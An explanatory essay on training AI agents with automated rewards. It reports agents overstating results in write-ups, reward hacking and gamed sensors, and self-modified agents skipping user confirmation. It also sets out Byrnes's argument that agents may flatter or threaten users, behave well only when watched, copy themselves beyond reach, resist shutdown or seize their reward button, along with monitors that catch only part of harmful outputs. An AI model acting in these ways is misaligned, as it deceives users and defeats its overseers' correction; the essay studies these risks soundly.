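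The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's would have raised it to 51.5 and Claude Fable 5's to 50.2. Epoch AI also found that the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent such a method themselves.

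The test covers a single technique and sets a high standard, since most human researchers, given the same budget and a few days, wouldn't match a successful published method either. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is also already slightly dated because AI is advancing quickly.

An agent can score its new technique by training a model with it and measuring whether the model improves, so the lack of a check can't be the whole explanation. The difference is probably in how much time and money each check takes and how much it reveals. Lean checks a proof quickly, and its result is final. A training experiment is expensive, its result varies from run to run, and a small gain may disappear with another model or at a larger scale. An agent can also report the best of several noisy runs as a discovery, which may be one source of the overstated write-ups.

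DiscoRL shows that a machine can improve on human training methods under better conditions than Epoch AI's agents had. Its researchers had fixed the form of the answer in advance and could calculate which way to adjust it, while Epoch AI's agents had to decide for themselves what kind of idea to look for.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The autumn's results fit this description well, with results on decades-old conjectures among the verifiable tasks and one modest training method among the open-ended ones. The two categories are not fixed, though. Natural-language proofs were hard to check automatically until DeepSeek trained a verifier for them, and InnovationEval falls somewhere between the two.

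AI may also speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as AI models had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, takes this as a sign that AI could soon improve itself without human help. That may be right, but a laboratory where people choose the directions and AI does much of the work would produce the same speed-up. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company adopted, while people still decided which problems mattered.

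Research papers show a similar division of labour. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the systems generate their own training signal, while a person audits the outcome and decides what to use. Very few run with no human review, and even fewer can rewrite their own definition of "better". Chen and colleagues add that the most advanced work happens inside companies and is visible only when those companies choose to publish it.

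### The people who build the practice tasks

Outside games and formal proofs, someone has to build a checker, a program that tests whether the AI has done the task. Suppose a developer wants an agent to learn to book flights. It can't practise on a real airline's site, because thousands of failed attempts would disrupt the service. Engineers instead build a copy of the site and fill it with invented flights and passengers. They write tasks, such as finding the cheapest morning flight to Lisbon with one checked bag, and a checker that looks in the copy's database for the right booking. Then people try to fool the checker and fix any flaws they find. The copied site, tasks and checker together are called a training environment.

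Building training environments for AI models has become an industry. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The same article, *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, noted that Mechanize, a small company that builds them, was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000. Epoch AI interviewed people in the business for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (January 2026), and one founder said a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

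For tasks without a programmable check, developers pay specialists to write questions and rubrics. Two companies that supply these specialists, Mercor and Surge AI, were each worth over $10 billion by late 2025. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. Some of this money was for work other than reinforcement learning, such as writing example answers and tests for finished models.

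Automated rewards still depend on human work, but they have changed what people produce and how much training each piece of work supports. A demonstration gives the model one answer to copy, whereas a task with a good checker can be used to score any number of attempts. If a task costs $1,000 to create and the model attempts it 1,000 times during training, the human work costs $1 per attempt. Once the model solves the task every time, the saving ends and the developer needs a harder task.

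Harder tasks also need people with rarer expertise. Almost anyone can judge whether a chatbot's answer is polite, but when only a few experts in the world can write a question, it is difficult to find another to check whether its rubric is fair. Models can do some of the work, but DeepSeek's test-writing model and Wei and colleagues' bug injector both still relied on working code that people had written.

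## Do automated rewards teach what people want?

A checker for flight bookings covers only part of what a traveller wants. It gives the full reward to an agent that books the right flight but also adds insurance the traveller didn't ask for.

Go and formal mathematics largely avoid this problem, because developers want the agent to win the game or prove the theorem. In most other work, the reward is only a proxy for what they want, and an agent can learn the wrong thing from it in two ways.

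One problem is reward hacking. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the example of the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where the boat scored points by spinning in circles while on fire. The developers wanted it to follow the course, but it could score points without doing so.

The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from it elsewhere. A robot that practises leaving buildings where every exit has a green door may learn to look for green doors instead of exits. In a building with a blue exit door and a green cupboard door, it will navigate competently to the cupboard. Changing the score could fix the boat's behaviour, but the robot's reward was already correct, and it needed more varied practice.

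In 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking in its production training led to wider misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intended. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) is a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute. If the effect is common, a flawed checker could cause harm well beyond the tasks it scores.

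### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent optimizing a single measurement, such as profit or exam results, wouldn't reliably do what its user wants. They propose a reward function that combines many measurements and changes in response to the user. A neural network would compute the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the world.

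A weighted sum is a simple version. If the measurements are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the reward is

$$r_w = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise $r_w$. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights $w$ to increase the user's reported satisfaction.

Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the reward is the number of steps in thousands plus the hours of sleep. A hard training plan produces 15,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, for a reward of 20. A gentler plan produces 9,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, for a reward of 17, so the agent recommends the hard plan. When the user complains of exhaustion, the system triples the weight on sleep. The hard plan now earns 30 and the gentler one 33, so the agent recommends the gentler plan instead. The user corrected the goal by complaining, and didn't have to write any examples of good coaching.

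Silver and Sutton think this design could make agents safer. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the goal long before that. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. They acknowledge that, like human goal-setting, it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

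They also expect that an agent which keeps learning will cope better with changes such as a pandemic or a broken machine, and will notice when it is distressing people. They think the need for real-world experience may slow AI self-improvement, because physical experiments take time. The delay would be small in mathematics and software, where a system can test an idea in seconds.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase certain risks. An agent that acts by itself for months gives people fewer opportunities to step in. One that moves away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to understand.

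"Welcome to the Era of Experience" lists as one benefit that an agent could learn to "circumvent malfunctioning hardware". This ability also carries a risk, because an agent with a goal could treat a person switching it off as another malfunction to get around.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement learning. But he expects Silver and Sutton's plan to produce an agent that doesn't care what happens to people and cooperates only while it benefits from doing so.

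Byrnes first argues that an agent could game the measurements. A step counter records movement, so the agent could score higher by attaching it to a paint shaker. In the fitness example, a shaken counter showing 60,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep would earn 84, far more than either honest plan. The user might notice and complain, and the system might then ignore the step counter, but the agent would look for another loophole, perhaps in how the system measures sleep. Byrnes calls the range of possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". He thinks adjusting the weights won't help because no setting of them is safe to maximise.

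If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent can earn more reward by making the user happier, or by flattering, deceiving or threatening them into saying they are happy. Which of these it does depends on what works, and a more capable agent has more options.

Developers already deal with reward hacking by watching what an agent does, switching it off if it misbehaves, and changing the reward or the environment. Byrnes says this is a great approach for now, but his central argument is that it will stop working once an agent can plan well enough to expect these corrections. An agent that expects its developers to interfere with its goal will plan for that, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It could, for instance, behave well while they are watching or copy itself somewhere they can't reach. Products could therefore keep improving and making money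 until correction fails.

Warning signs might appear before then, such as a clumsy attempt at deception. Byrnes expects developers to train away the signs, congratulate themselves and carry on.

Many people find this implausible because today's chatbots seem kind. Byrnes thinks that impression is fair evidence about chatbots but not about the agents Silver and Sutton describe. When a model sees the letter "a" come next in pretraining, it becomes more likely to write "a" itself, so observing human behaviour directly makes it behave similarly. A model that has read many considerate replies tends to write them too.

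A pure reinforcement learner has no such link. Byrnes imagines it watching a man join a queue and get an ice cream. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream, which gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. In the same way, it could learn everything about kindness as a fact about how people behave without becoming kind. Most people pick up values from those around them. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which nobody knows how to write into a reward function.

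This part of the argument applies best to an agent with no pretraining, which is how Sequoia describes the plan at Silver's company. It is weaker for systems like DeepSeek R1, which started from human text. Byrnes says that models trained with more reinforcement learning already behave somewhat more callously. It isn't clear how much of that training would undo what a model learned from people.

### Would reward hacking stall progress first?

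One objection in the comments on Byrnes's post is that reward hacking should hold back capabilities too. Suppose a company sets a million AI researchers to work, and they learn to write papers that look good to reviewers but contain methods that don't work. The company gets nothing useful until it fixes the problem, and the fix might also help align the system. On this view, AlphaZero could become superhuman at chess because the game offers no way to cheat, and AI won't do the same in messier fields until someone makes the rewards there equally hard to game.

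Byrnes replies that people can wait before giving the reward. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, the owner checks the bank account, allows time for problems to emerge, and only then presses a reward button. The owner can judge the result without knowing how to achieve it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. An agent that can learn from such rare rewards could become very profitable while its only goal is still the button press. He says the same method wouldn't produce trustworthy safety research. Experts have disagreed for years about which safety arguments are sound, so an agent rewarded for convincing them would learn to persuade them whether or not its arguments were sound.

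The commenter answered that in many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The evidence on models that grade their own work supports this for proofs but not for trivia, and nobody has shown whether safety research is more like proofs or trivia.

Another commenter suggested how a sympathetic reader might defend Silver. On this view, the alignment problem is real and his sketch doesn't solve it, but developers will have time to improve the sketch before any system can do irreparable harm. This defence assumes that abilities will grow gradually enough for people to survive early failures and learn from them.

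Recent experience gives some support to both sides. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted boundaries. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models, which it suspects is due to better training environments. So developers can still find and fix faults, but in this case they began only after the audits had missed the problem. Anthropic also says that reducing reward hacking is getting harder.

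Continual learning corrects some errors by itself. If an agent pursues a mistaken goal and earns a low reward, it learns from the result, and Byrnes accepts that most goal misgeneralisation would disappear this way. He makes an exception for actions that can't be undone, such as the agent editing its own reward function, and for situations the agent avoids. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would feel rewarding, but the person never tries it and so never learns to want it.

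Developers could instead assume that an agent might have bad motives and restrict what it can do, an approach known as AI control. One commenter favours this partly because developers can reset an AI's memory before it learns how to defeat their safeguards. Byrnes objects that AI control puts people in a contest with ever more capable opponents. Regular resets would also interrupt the lifelong stream of experience that Silver and Sutton want agents to have.

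Byrnes's argument is strongest as a criticism of the two-level reward, which has no evident protection against an agent that manipulates the user's feedback. His near-certainty about the outcome is harder to justify. He is making predictions about algorithms that don't exist yet, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists, partly because some very capable people are also kind.

### Right answers with empty reasoning

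Silver and Sutton's worry about less readable reasoning is easier to test. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues asked whether RLVR teaches a model to write reasoning that supports its answer.

They used two measures. The first, causal importance, tests whether the model relies on its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token $k$ and made the model answer early. They then compared the probability $p_k$ of its eventual answer at that point with the probability $p_T$ after all $T$ tokens:

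$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the model is 90% sure of its answer before it starts reasoning and stays 90% sure throughout, the score is zero, and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second, the score is about 0.27 bits.

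The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether an outsider can follow the reasoning. The researchers removed the answer from the text and had GPT-4o-mini work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. The score is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 if they don't.

Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of task, such as geometry problems and matrix puzzles. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On some puzzles the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the question.

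The likely reason is that the model didn't need to reason on those tasks. The researchers trained another copy to answer immediately. Where both scores had ended below 0.15, this copy was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. Where at least one score was higher, reasoning added about 18 points. Both scores also rose reliably on tasks where RLVR had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. This is fairly reassuring for anyone who wants to monitor a model's reasoning, since it seems to be most informative where the model depends on it. But the models were small, and a larger one can probably do more without writing out its reasoning.

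Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For one, they took eight of the worst tasks and first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also improved.

The other remedy used no examples. The researchers added one of the two scores to the reward for a correct answer, which made the reasoning clearer and more relevant with little or no loss of accuracy. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also tested a stricter version that removes any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. The score still doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true, so a clear argument for a wrong answer can get full marks.

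Readable reasoning doesn't require human raters. In these experiments, rewarding only the answer made the reasoning hard to read, and another automated reward largely fixed this.

While inventing a deliberately convoluted program, the Absolute Zero model based on Llama 3.1 8B wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that self-play may still need human oversight.

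A single remark is weak evidence of a dangerous goal. The proposer earns more for tasks that the solver often fails, so the reward encourages something close to an intention to outsmart a machine. The reward had nothing to do with humans, and the remark's mention of them may come from text seen in pretraining. Yu and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because a model's written reasoning may have little to do with what it does, whether that reasoning looks dangerous or harmless.

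### Learning to finish the job

Agents can also pick up bad habits from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from Absolute Zero's, studied agents that save notes on past tasks and consult them later. The models' parameters stay fixed, but Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning includes adapting in this way.

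The agents gathered experience only from ordinary tasks, such as navigating websites. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and measured how often they complied. As a control, they replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the results on BrowserART, a safety test for agents that use a web browser:

| Model | Complied before gaining experience | With experience | With longer instructions instead |
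|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The last column rules out longer prompts merely distracting the models. When Zhao and colleagues examined cases where an agent switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, they usually traced the switch to notes about how to carry out a task. Harmless tasks teach agents a lot about getting things done but nothing about when to refuse. Consulting more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

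Adding examples of refusals to the memory limited the damage, but the agents also began refusing harmless requests. Someone has to decide which requests the agents should refuse, since success on ordinary tasks doesn't show which ones those are.

A newer test, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), gives agents more freedom to change themselves. The agent was a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, finances and health records. After each practice task, it could rewrite its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools, depending on the experiment. It received feedback on whether it had completed the task, but never on whether it had done so safely.

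In the final tests, agents that had changed themselves completed 47% of tasks, compared with 36% for unchanged copies. They also committed safety failures in 44% of tests, while the unchanged copies committed none. This gap exaggerates the danger because the researchers had searched for cases where only the changed agent failed. Across all the task versions they tried during the search, the failure rates were 32% for changed agents and 24% for unchanged ones. These rates also come from a search for failures, so they aren't estimates of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

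A sensible improvement can go wrong in a new setting, as these failures show. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked, instead of by default. Others extended a rule that suited one task to all future tasks, or took a need for speed as permission to skip asking for confirmation.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent sends its answer. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. A faulty tool can leak information even when the agent's reasoning for calling it looks harmless, so better reasoning wouldn't catch every problem.

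### Raters can be flattered

Human feedback has a similar weakness, since a rater's approval is also a stand-in for what people want. Suppose raters choose between an accurate answer and a flattering one that is slightly wrong, and they prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. In the usual reward model, this preference corresponds to a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and $\beta$ is again the weight on the drift penalty, reinforcement learning will eventually make it give the flattering answer with probability

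$$\frac{1.5^{1/\beta}}{1.5^{1/\beta} + 1}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is 60%, the same as the raters' preference. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 98%, so training has greatly amplified the raters' mild bias.

The result of this calculation would be the same if a test suite, rather than a person, made the error and gave a broken program the same small advantage. Reward hacking is therefore a risk of strong optimisation against any imperfect score. An agent learning to plan around its developers is also such a risk, because Byrnes's argument for it applies whether the reward comes from a person or a program.

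The kind of mistake depends on the judge. A confident explanation doesn't change the result of running code, and Lean will reject a false proof however well it reads. Human raters can be swayed by confident writing, so rewarding their approval can also reward persuasiveness. But a person may notice unwanted travel insurance even if nobody thought to put it on a checklist. The main risk specific to automated rewards is that no person is there to catch a problem nobody anticipated. An agent that is also trained without human text misses the considerate habits it might have learned from it.

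People are harder to fool when they wait for results before judging. Someone may approve a flattering business plan and regret it when the business fails. Byrnes suggests delaying the reward, or adding an undo button that reverses whatever the model learned from a reward its user later regrets. Either would deal with much ordinary flattery, but he thinks a sufficiently capable agent would eventually try to take control of the button.
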